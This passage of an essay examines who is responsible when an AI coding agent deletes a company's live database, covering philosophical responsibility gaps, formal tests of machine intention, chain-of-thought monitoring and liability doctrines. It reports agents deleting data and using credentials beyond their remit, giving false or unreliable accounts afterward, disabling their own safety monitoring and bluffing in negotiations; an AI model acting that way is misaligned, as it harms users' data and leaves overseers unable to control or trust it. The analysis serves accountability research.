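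Matthias's argument protects this developer from blame for the particular deletion, but not for the release, because people at the company made that decision knowing the failure rate. A manufacturer that knows the failure rate of its lifts cannot predict which lift will strand which executive, but it can estimate how many failures to expect if it sells a thousand of them.

Philosophers call this kind of reply "tracing", because it follows a harm back to an earlier choice that someone did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but could have avoided driving. Tracing is sometimes easy. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the common law treats the poisoning as Grace's own crime. Unlike Grace, who wanted her husband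 dead, the developer did not want anyone's data deleted, so tracing can show at most that the developer was reckless or negligent.

Ezio Di Nucci goes further and holds that people who delegate a decision to a machine remain fully responsible for the result. In one example, hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the machine's decision would not have been. This seems right about blame. If the data-deleting agent destroys less data than human engineers do, releasing it may have been sensible, and tracing the deletion back to the release may lead to people who did nothing wrong.

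In his earlier article, Danaher also resists the idea that building any powerful autonomous machine is reckless. He says it would be unfair to blame designers for behavior they could not reasonably have expected. The developer in the example cannot use this defense, because it expected the behavior. Danaher's second point, that people do not blame the makers of other useful devices whenever someone misuses them, helps the developer more. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die on the road, and few people think this alone is reckless.

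Whether the developer deserves blame therefore depends on whether the risk was justified. An investigator can judge this without knowing what the agent intended, by asking how the failure rate compares with that of human engineers, how burdensome a confirmation step would have been, and whether customers knew the failure rate. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss a version of this reply based on factory quality control, where a buyer might accept batches in which 2.5 percent of the goods are defective. By that standard, a diagnostic system that is right 97.5 percent of the time could be acceptable, and nobody would have done wrong when it missed a tumor. The weakness of this reply is that the buyer has agreed to the defect rate, whereas a patient may never have heard of the system's error rate.

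Tracing also leaves a mismatch between the blame and the harm. Suppose two developers release equally risky agents after equally careful testing. One agent deletes some old test files and the other deletes a hospital's records. If the blame is for the release, both developers deserve the same amount, however angry the hospital's patients are. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a shortfall of this kind, in which people can properly assign less responsibility than seems called for. Blaming developers for careless releases reduces the shortfall but doesn't always remove it.

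### Many hands

Another way to reduce the shortfall in responsibility is to combine several people's partial shares. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility along the military chain of command, so that nobody has to bear all of it. Responsibility could similarly be divided among a model's developer, deployer and user.

Blame is hard to divide when many people contributed to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. A crew member went to sleep and left the ferry's doors open, someone else failed to check them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. According to the chapter, several people were responsible,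 and the difficulty is finding out how much each should answer for. This differs from a true responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible.

The PocketOS deletion looks much more like the ferry case, since people at several companies could have prevented it. Better records would help establish what each of them contributed, even if the agent's own reasoning stayed unclear.

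Blame shared among many people can still add up to too little. Danaher points out that large teams build sophisticated robots and that no individual member controls the result, so each may deserve only slight blame. If every member took reasonable care, there is no blame to share, because blameless contributions do not combine into a blameworthy one.

Voting can have a similar effect, because even a careful procedure can produce a decision that none of the voters supports. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a committee puzzle from Philip Pettit about a pay cut, and a company could release an agent in the same way. Suppose three managers vote separately on whether the agent is useful, whether it is safe enough and whether customers can recover from its mistakes, and agree to release it only if all three claims win a majority. Each manager rejects a different claim and so opposes the release,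 but every claim passes by two votes to one and the agent is released. Each manager can then say that they voted against a claim the release depended on, although this excuse is weakened by the fact that all three could have seen the result and objected.

### The nearest human

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and found that a person could be held responsible despite having little control over the system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about her idea, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant,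 the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber car.

Critics who told Crane that he had given the agent too much access were also blaming the nearest human. They were partly right, because PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. But Crane did not know what the token could do, and Railway did. Elish's observation is a reason to compare what each party knew and controlled before blaming the user, though the user may still be at fault.

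Adding a human supervisor can make the problem worse. A supervisor who approves hundreds of commands a day without being able to assess them adds little safety, but gives everyone else somebody to blame. Buddeberg (2026) writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a supervisor would need to understand the system well enough to follow its proposals, know the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to weigh them. Matthias had already noticed a difficulty with this in the case of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, since nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

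Expertise does not always help either. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a tumor is malignant but defers to an AI system that calls it benign, because the system has a better record and has been right before when they disagreed. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist's own judgment was correct, but routinely overruling a more accurate system would be a poor policy. His superiors could easily blame him, yet it is hard to say what he should have done differently on the evidence he had.

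### Answering for a machine

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the debate rests on a confusion. If people can trace the harm to someone, they can hold that person responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, then there is no gap in responsibility. Demanding a culprit would be a mistake, as it would be after a flood, however angry the victims were.

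Defenders of the responsibility gap need to explain why a machine is different from a flood. Johannes Himmelreich says there is a gap only when something with at least minimal agency does the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* finds these conditions plausible. The PocketOS agent arguably has minimal agency, and many people would blame an engineer who deleted a production volume without checking. But it is doubtful that nobody was responsible, given how many people had left the agent able to delete the volume. Himmelreich's comparison with a human explains why such cases feel different from floods, but it does not refute Tigard, who can reply that the feeling is a habit carried over from dealing with people.

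Tigard also argues that blame is only one way of holding people responsible, and that asking them for reasons can serve some of the same purposes. The developer in the example can explain why it released the agent, what it found in testing and why it thought the risk acceptable. Customers have good reason to demand these answers even if they end up blaming nobody.

The developer may still be unable to say why the agent deleted this particular volume. Buddeberg argues that once nobody understands how a system reaches its conclusions, people can explain why they used it but can no longer justify what it concluded. For example, in its blog post, Railway could account for its missing delay but could only guess at why the agent acted as it did. There may therefore be a gap in answerability too, which better logs and tools for studying models could narrow. Moreover, as *Responsibility Gaps* notes,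 an explanation does not obviously meet a need for redress.

### Taking responsibility

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can close them by declaring that they take responsibility, much as they can give permission by consenting. Champagne and Tonkens had proposed that a military commander accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this but argues, more modestly, that people can make themselves answerable, beforehand or afterward, for harm that an AI system causes.

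Lang and colleagues propose that, in hospitals, clinicians, institutions, programmers and their companies each take on some responsibility for errors for which they are not strictly to blame, so that the radiologist does not bear all of it.

The developer in the example could promise before release to investigate every deletion, explain it publicly and apologise. This would give the developer a reason to keep good logs. The promise would also mean more than one made after the harm, when an apology may be mere public relations. But a promise cannot make someone guilty of an act they neither foresaw nor controlled, just as a mother does not become guilty of her son's theft by offering to go to prison for him. The proposal is also least likely to work for the companies whose promises people most need, because those that expect frequent and costly failures have the most to gain from promising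 nothing.

A society could impose responsibility instead of waiting for people to volunteer for it. Danaher considers treating senior managers like military commanders, who are held responsible for their troops' actions. Managers would know the rule in advance and might release products more cautiously. As a warning, he cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Punishing a manager who knew about the risk of deletions would be easier to defend, but the ordinary idea of recklessness may be enough to justify that.

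### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher's 2022 article defends some responsibility gaps. In a tragic decision, every option wrongs someone. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, for example, may feel guilty and be blamed by others whatever she does. If a machine makes the choice, no human has to bear the guilt or blame, and the machine does not suffer from it. But this works only if people resist the urge to find someone to blame afterwards.

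The argument does very little for the developer in the example, because deleting a customer's live database by mistake is not a tragic choice. No one had a competing claim to have it deleted. Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable. He acknowledges the danger of "agency laundering", in which a company hides its own part in a harm behind a complicated machine. He takes an example from earlier work on this danger by Rubel and colleagues, in which Facebook denied responsibility for the part its automated recommendation system had played in antisemitic advertising. To guard against this, Danaher recommends that people openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. That is good advice, but a company that wants to hide its part in a harm is unlikely to welcome the discussion.

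### Being responsible and holding responsible

Recent work has not ended the dispute. The Cambridge chapter argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the deadlock to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think a person's knowledge and control determine whether that person is responsible, and that resentment is at best a guide to whether they are. Others, following Strawson, think the practice of holding one another responsible comes first and makes people responsible.

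Some philosophers hold that the facts about responsibility come before people's feelings and practices of blame, so a lack of control can leave everyone blameless, however strongly people feel. Strawsonians hold that these feelings and practices help determine who is responsible, which makes it harder to find a responsibility gap, where no one can be blamed. Oimann and Tollon found no Strawsonian author who believed in such a gap. This is suggestive, but they examined only seven authors and sorted them partly by vocabulary, placing those who relied on words such as "control" and "autonomy" in the group that puts the facts first. Since the usual argument for a gap is about control, its defenders were likely to be placed in that group.

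The disagreement matters less when the developer knew its agent's failure rate. That developer had knowledge and control when it released the agent, and people already resent those who knowingly expose others to unjustified risks, so both camps can blame it for a reckless release. They disagree about the careful developer whose agent does something unforeseeable, and there is a strong argument that nobody deserves blame in that case.

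### Who should pay

Even if nobody deserves blame, someone may still have to pay. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concludes that manufacturers can be neither responsible nor liable. The conclusion about liability needs the further premise that only people who deserve blame should pay, which Danaher rejects. He thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close than gaps in deserved punishment, because the law can make one party pay for another's acts, require payment without fault, or draw on an insurance fund.

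The case for making the developer pay rests on considerations other than blame, such as whether it profits from the agent and whether it is best placed to prevent the next deletion. A developer might owe compensation even if releasing the agent was reasonable, while a reckless employee may deserve severe blame but have no money to pay compensation.

Matthias describes a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole through nobody's fault, and says that society collectively bears the cost of such accidents. His example makes it easy to miss the question of who should pay, because the public agency that loses the vehicle also chose to send it. The car rental firms made no such choice, so even if the coding agent's makers and users are all blameless, that is no reason to leave the loss with the firms.

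## Tests of whether AI systems have intentions

Several arguments about blame depend on facts about machines that nobody has established. Sparrow would excuse an officer only if the weapon has ends of its own, and List would hold an AI system responsible only if its moral judgments can guide what it does. Computer scientists have tried to make such claims testable by defining intention through what an agent would have done in different circumstances. A system can meet these definitions without being conscious, and investigators can partly check whether it does by running it again.

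### Defining intention without consciousness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They model the agent's situation with variables, equations for how the variables affect one another, the probabilities the agent assigns to each possible situation, and a utility function, which gives a number for how much the agent values each possible state of the world. An agent that takes action a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

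E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, O ← oₐ)]

The left side is the expected utility of a, where u is the utility function and E averages it over the situations the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. On the right, a′ is an alternative action, and "max" picks the best one from a chosen set of alternatives. The expression O ← oₐ means that the outcomes in O keep the values a would have given them, whatever the agent does. The inequality holds if, with those outcomes guaranteed, some alternative would have been at least as good as a. In addition, no smaller part of O can be enough, which excludes by-products such as the death of a bystander a bomber did not want to kill.

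Suppose the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could either delete the volume or stop. It valued a working credential at 10 and the loss of live customer data at −4, was sure that deletion would fix the credential, and saw a 5 percent chance that the volume held live data. Deleting was then worth 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8, and stopping was worth 0. If the credential had been certain to work anyway, stopping would have been worth 10 and the agent would have stopped, so it intended to get a working credential. If instead any live data would have been lost either way, stopping would have been worth −0.2 and the agent would still have deleted the volume, so the data loss was a side effect.

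The loss remains a side effect even if the agent was certain that the data was live. Deleting would then have been worth 6 and stopping still 0, so the agent would have gone ahead, and guaranteeing the loss would not have given it a reason to stop. The formula captures what lawyers call direct intent, which roughly corresponds to purpose in the *Model Penal Code*. An engineer who deleted the volume with the same certainty and the same aim would have acted with knowledge, the next grade down. Proving purpose requires finding out what the agent valued, while proving knowledge requires finding out what probability it assigned to the loss.

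The result also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a trolley will kill five people unless it is diverted onto a side track and stopped by the body of a man there. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, someone who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, that person intends his death. Similarly, the PocketOS agent intended to delete the volume as a means of fixing the credential, but it intended to destroy the records only if its model of the world represented the volume and its contents as a single thing, and nobody knows whether it did.

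Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, and their definition does not mention intention:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − k) / N

φ is the harm, Pr is a probability, and δ is how much more likely the harm was with action a than with the alternative a′. k is the extra cost of a′ over a, or zero if a′ was no costlier. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost count for less as an excuse. The final degree is the highest that any alternative yields.

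Suppose that asking a human first would have prevented the loss, that k is 1, and that N is 10. If the agent estimated a 5 percent chance of the loss, its blameworthiness is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. If someone who had checked the volume would have put the chance at 90 percent, the figure is 0.81. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow either probability. They say that a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings should be judged by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. With the second probability, the measure is an objective standard much like negligence and can be applied without knowing what the agent believed.

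### Reading intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work and correct a flaw in it. To intend a particular result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender that gains utility whenever its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the recommender, although it can do nothing to cause it. On the older definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference:

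E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π̂, Y ← y in W)]

U is total utility. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, and π̂ is an alternative policy. Y is the set of outcomes fixed at the values y that π would have produced, and W is the set of circumstances in which they are fixed. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary.

No one can simply read a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a test that uses only behaviour:

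Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y ← y in W)

M is a causal model of the system's environment, and Γ is the system, treated as something that adopts a policy for each environment. If the system changes its policy once the outcomes in Y are guaranteed, it intended those outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always adopts the best policy for its environment and never keeps its original policy when an alternative would do equally well.

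An investigator could apply this test to the PocketOS deletion by rerunning the task with a credential that already works. If the agent no longer deletes the volume, the working credential was its aim. In another rerun, the investigator could tell the agent that the customers' records will disappear whatever it does. If it still deletes the volume to fix the credential, losing the records was not its aim. Labelling the volume as live customer data would instead test whether the agent would have gone ahead if it had known what the volume held.

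Ward and colleagues tried the test on a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its aim. An agent trained with coins in varied places went for the coin wherever it was. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change in advice showed that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

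In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

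The same problem would affect the PocketOS reruns. A "live customer data" label gives the agent information, but it may also trigger caution the agent learned in training, so a change in behaviour would not by itself show what the agent had believed before. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also very permissive, because it can ascribe intent to anything that adapts. A thermostat that turns off the boiler when the sun warms the room arguably meets it. This is harmless if "intention" is a technical term for what a system's behaviour depends on, but a jury asked to condemn someone would expect the word to mean more.

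### Persistence and improvised tactics

Gervais and Nay looked for the signs courts use to infer purpose in people, such as persistence and changing methods when obstructed. In their first experiment, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the environment kept breaking. Software packages went missing, file permissions failed, network ports clashed and configuration files became corrupted. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the faults, and logged the agent's reasoning and actions.

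The agent almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and often referred to its earlier failures. It gave up in some trials but never replaced the objective with a different one. It succeeded more often when all four faults occurred together than when the faults were mild. Gervais and Nay think this is because it then stopped using the broken tools instead of trying to patch them. In several trials that they counted as abandoned, the agent had written complete code that the environment prevented it from running.

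The second experiment consisted of 100 negotiations over a software licence. One agent had to keep costs low, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in less than half the rounds allowed. The agents wrote terms that nobody had suggested to them. They also opened with extreme figures and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

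Gervais and Nay say that their controlled experiments covered selected behaviours, do not represent all AI systems, and do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human steering. They present this as a further sign of how far AI systems now act on their own. It is also a reason for caution, because an AI system helped judge how purposeful the AI agents looked.

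The results are good evidence that the agents organised their behaviour around a task. But it is not surprising that the objective never changed, because the researchers had written the task into the prompt and the agents' training presumably rewarded finishing tasks. The researchers also did not compare the agents with human programmers or with a simple script that tries a list of remedies in order, so it is hard to tell how much of the agents' persistence needs to be explained by purpose.

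*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a more general criticism by comparing research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want a system to have, with experiments in the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were looking for, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. In one of the ape experiments, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of Nim, a chimpanzee he had been teaching to sign, and concluded that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied what his teachers had just signed.

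A model that invents a budget ceiling may likewise do so only because bluffs are common at that stage of negotiations in the human writing it was trained on. Or it may bluff because doing so lowers the price. Ward and colleagues' test could help separate these explanations. If the bluff disappears once the price is settled but other terms remain open, it probably served to lower the price. Gervais and Nay's results do not show which explanation is right.

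Even if the agents really were pursuing their tasks, this would do little to show that an agent meant to cause harm. Persistence at building a server is evidence of an aim to build a server. In the PocketOS case, such persistence would suggest that the agent was trying to get past the credential problem, which hardly anyone disputes. The rental firms might want to know whether the agent was aware of what it was destroying, and the experiments did not measure that.

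### What a system says and writes

Asking an AI system for its reasons is the simplest test of its intentions, but the answers are weak evidence. The PocketOS agent's confession was nearly worthless, and a case from OpenAI shows that denials are no better. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

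A prosecutor would use a human suspect's false denial as evidence of guilt, since innocent people have less reason to lie. That reasoning is harder to apply to the agent, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive, and it is unclear whether the agent meant to. It may have been hiding its actions, or it may have lacked a usable record of them and produced the answer that usually follows such a question. OpenAI could not determine which, even with its own logs and access to the model, and a court relying on an outside expert would usually have less evidence.

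A model's account of itself can also be wrong without any deception. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer roughly while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing but learned to add in some other way.

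Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence of intent than a later explanation because the model produces it before the act and often uses it to work out what to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, argued that developers could monitor this text for "the intent to misbehave", but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last.

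*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what steps a model took and why it took them. A court interested in intent needs to know why. An agent's written reasoning may accurately record that it looked for a token, found one and sent a command, without showing why it did this instead of asking for help. This can happen even when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

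Models' written reasoning is also likely to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better initial training and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

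The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This affects investigations as well as live monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), an earlier AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, lists auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents as three kinds of oversight that may become harder.

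Written reasoning is more useful for proving intent than for disproving it. If the PocketOS agent had written that the volume held live bookings and that it would delete them anyway, this would be serious evidence of knowledge, particularly if reruns produced the same reasoning and the same deletion. The absence of such a statement would be much weaker evidence of ignorance, because the model may not have written down everything that influenced it.

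Victims may never see the record of an AI system's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed AI companies' products in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of a model's reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Several of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A summary written by another model is a poor basis for deciding what an agent was aware of, because it could omit the one clause that shows whether the agent knew of a risk or made a mistaken guess.

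### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it processes text. In principle, this could directly answer the question about the PocketOS deletion. If researchers could find the pattern that represents "this is live customer data", they could check whether it was present just before the agent issued the command. They could then suppress or strengthen the pattern to see whether the agent's choice changed. This second step is necessary because a model can represent a fact that has no effect on what it does.

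Researchers have done this kind of work in simpler cases, such as the addition problem, but Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas a coding agent may process many pages of code, error messages and instructions before it acts. It is also unclear what pattern would count as an intention. A representation of the deletion might reflect a plan, a prediction of what usually comes next or the rule forbidding it.

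US federal courts consider whether an expert's method has been tested, what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. No method that claims to identify a model's intentions has an established error rate. Researchers could begin to measure one by training some models to have known hidden aims and others to have none, then giving them to investigators who don't know which is which. They would count how often the investigators identify the aims correctly and how often they report a hidden aim in a model that has none. Good results would still leave some doubt about whether the method can identify aims that nobody planted.

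### What could be proved in court

Behaviour across varied situations is currently the best source of evidence. Investigators can put a model through the same situation 500 times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human defendant, if they have the same version and a full record of what it was processing. The agent's output may vary from run to run, so the result would be a frequency. If it deleted the volume in 60 percent of runs with a broken credential and in none with a working one, the broken credential was almost certainly part of the reason.

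Such evidence could probably show, to the civil standard of more likely than not, that an agent took a step in order to complete its task. This is purpose in a functional sense, which a court would first have to accept. Showing it would fall well short of showing that the agent aimed to harm anyone, and nothing public about the PocketOS deletion suggests such an aim.

Knowledge would be harder to prove, but possible in a favourable case. Suppose the logs showed that an agent had read a warning that the volume was live and had written that customers would lose their bookings. Suppose also that it reliably avoided the deletion when rerun with an empty volume. A civil court might reasonably find that it had acted with knowledge, at least in the functional sense. The PocketOS evidence points away from knowledge, because the only account of what the agent believed is its own unreliable statement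 that it had guessed wrong.

Recklessness is no easier to prove here than knowledge, although it is a lower grade of fault, because someone would have to show that the agent registered the danger and went ahead anyway. An agent that never registered the danger could have issued the same command. Only negligence can be judged from conduct alone, and deleting a volume without checking its contents is easy to criticise as negligent.

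Some crimes, such as negligent homicide, require only negligence, and some require no guilty state of mind at all. For the rest, the prosecution would have to prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, and no current method could show that a language model had any of these in the ordinary sense. People already describe AI publicly in terms the evidence does not support. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, write that AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026, and they call one intrusion by OpenAI's agents a "conspiracy", which in criminal law requires an agreement and a purpose. Their main claim, that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, is easier to defend.

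Better records would help soonest. An investigator needs the model version, the text it was processing, its full written reasoning and every command it sent. Someone has to preserve these before a routine update or deletion removes them. Developers could also regularly publish measurements of how far their models' reasoning can be trusted. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that outsiders could see which one had failed first. A court could use these figures to decide how much weight to give a model's written reasoning.

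State AI laws in the United States require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could report an incident on time and still be unable to reproduce it when the case came to court.

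## Legal rules that need no proof of intent

Courts dealt with harm from mindless things for centuries before software existed. They developed rules that make someone pay without proof of what the thing meant to do, and in some cases without proof that anyone was careless.

### Deodands and animals

In medieval England, an object or animal that caused a person's death became a deodand, and its owner had to forfeit it or pay its value to the Crown. A coroner's jury decided whether the thing had caused the death and what it was worth. The owner was liable even if he had been careful, and the victim's family had no right to the money. Railways made the rule expensive. After a train ran into a landslip at Sonning in 1841 and several passengers died, the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and that year gave families the right to sue anyone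 whose wrongful act or neglect had killed a relative.

A deodand would not help PocketOS's customers. Nobody died, so the rule would not apply, and a developer that forfeited one copy of a language model would lose almost nothing, because it could make another.

The law on animals is more useful because courts can assign liability without deciding what the animal wanted. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* traces the liability system back to disputes between medieval farmers over grazing livestock. Owners of straying cattle are still often liable for the damage, however careful they were. People who keep tigers are strictly liable for the injuries one would expect from a tiger. For a dog or a horse, the traditional rule requires the victim to prove that a dangerous tendency unusual in that kind of animal caused the injury, and that the keeper knew or had reason to know of it. The keeper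 can reply that the victim provoked the animal or knowingly took the risk.

Courts are unlikely to apply the law of animals to a coding agent, but a developer whose own tests show the agent running destructive commands is in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. Crane's claim that a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025 would be evidence that the developer knew of a danger, although a faulty read-only mode is a different tendency from searching through files for keys. The dog rule can excuse an owner who never learns that the dog bites because he never watches it. The words "reason to know" limit this excuse but do not remove it.

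### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities comes largely from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They failed to seal some disused mine shafts under the site, and the water burst through them into Fletcher's coal mine. The court made Rylands pay for the damage even though he had not been careless himself.

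As English courts now apply the rule, the claimant must prove that the defendant put land to an extraordinary use, that something dangerous escaped from it, and that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of damage that followed. The defendant has a defence if a stranger or an extreme natural event caused the escape, or if the claimant had consented to the danger.

American courts ask instead whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts follow, gives six factors:

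- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- how suitable the place is
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

The victim must show that the activity qualifies and that it caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, such as a blast injury from dynamite. The victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages, and under the later *Restatement (Third)*, people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it cannot use the rule.

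Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI belongs in this category because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes, more narrowly, that courts could apply the doctrine to training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

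Calo is probably right about coding agents. Software companies now use them routinely, and most courts would think them valuable. Ordinary care could also have prevented the PocketOS database deletion, since a confirmation step would have stopped it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago because careful handling could have prevented it. The doctrine also covers only bodily injury and damage to physical property, whereas the rental firms mainly lost bookings and working time. Henson's argument would be stronger for an experimental system controlling a chemical plant, if no reasonable effort could make it safe.

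### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. The victim must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee or something close to one, committed a wrong, and did so in a way sufficiently connected with the work. The employer's usual defences are that the worker was an independent contractor or was acting for his own purposes.

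Vicarious liability requires a wrong for the employer to answer for, even if the software that caused the harm is called an "agent". In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce holds that AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. If software cannot commit a wrong, nobody can be vicariously liable for it.

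A court or legislature could remove this obstacle by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. An engineer who deleted a volume without checking its contents would at least have been careless. But the first candidate for liability under this rule would be PocketOS, which gave the agent its task and was itself a victim. Anysphere might count as the employer instead. In 1946 the House of Lords held that a Liverpool harbour board that had hired out a driver with his machine was still his employer, because it controlled how he did the work. Anysphere similarly shaped how its agent carried out the task PocketOS gave it.

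Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning they stay with a party even when someone else does the work. A hospital, for example, may remain responsible for a patient's care after handing part of the treatment to a contractor. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement has more on how these duties apply to harm from AI. They could apply to a company that hands a sensitive task to a machine, even if the law does not treat the machine as an employee.

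### Negligence

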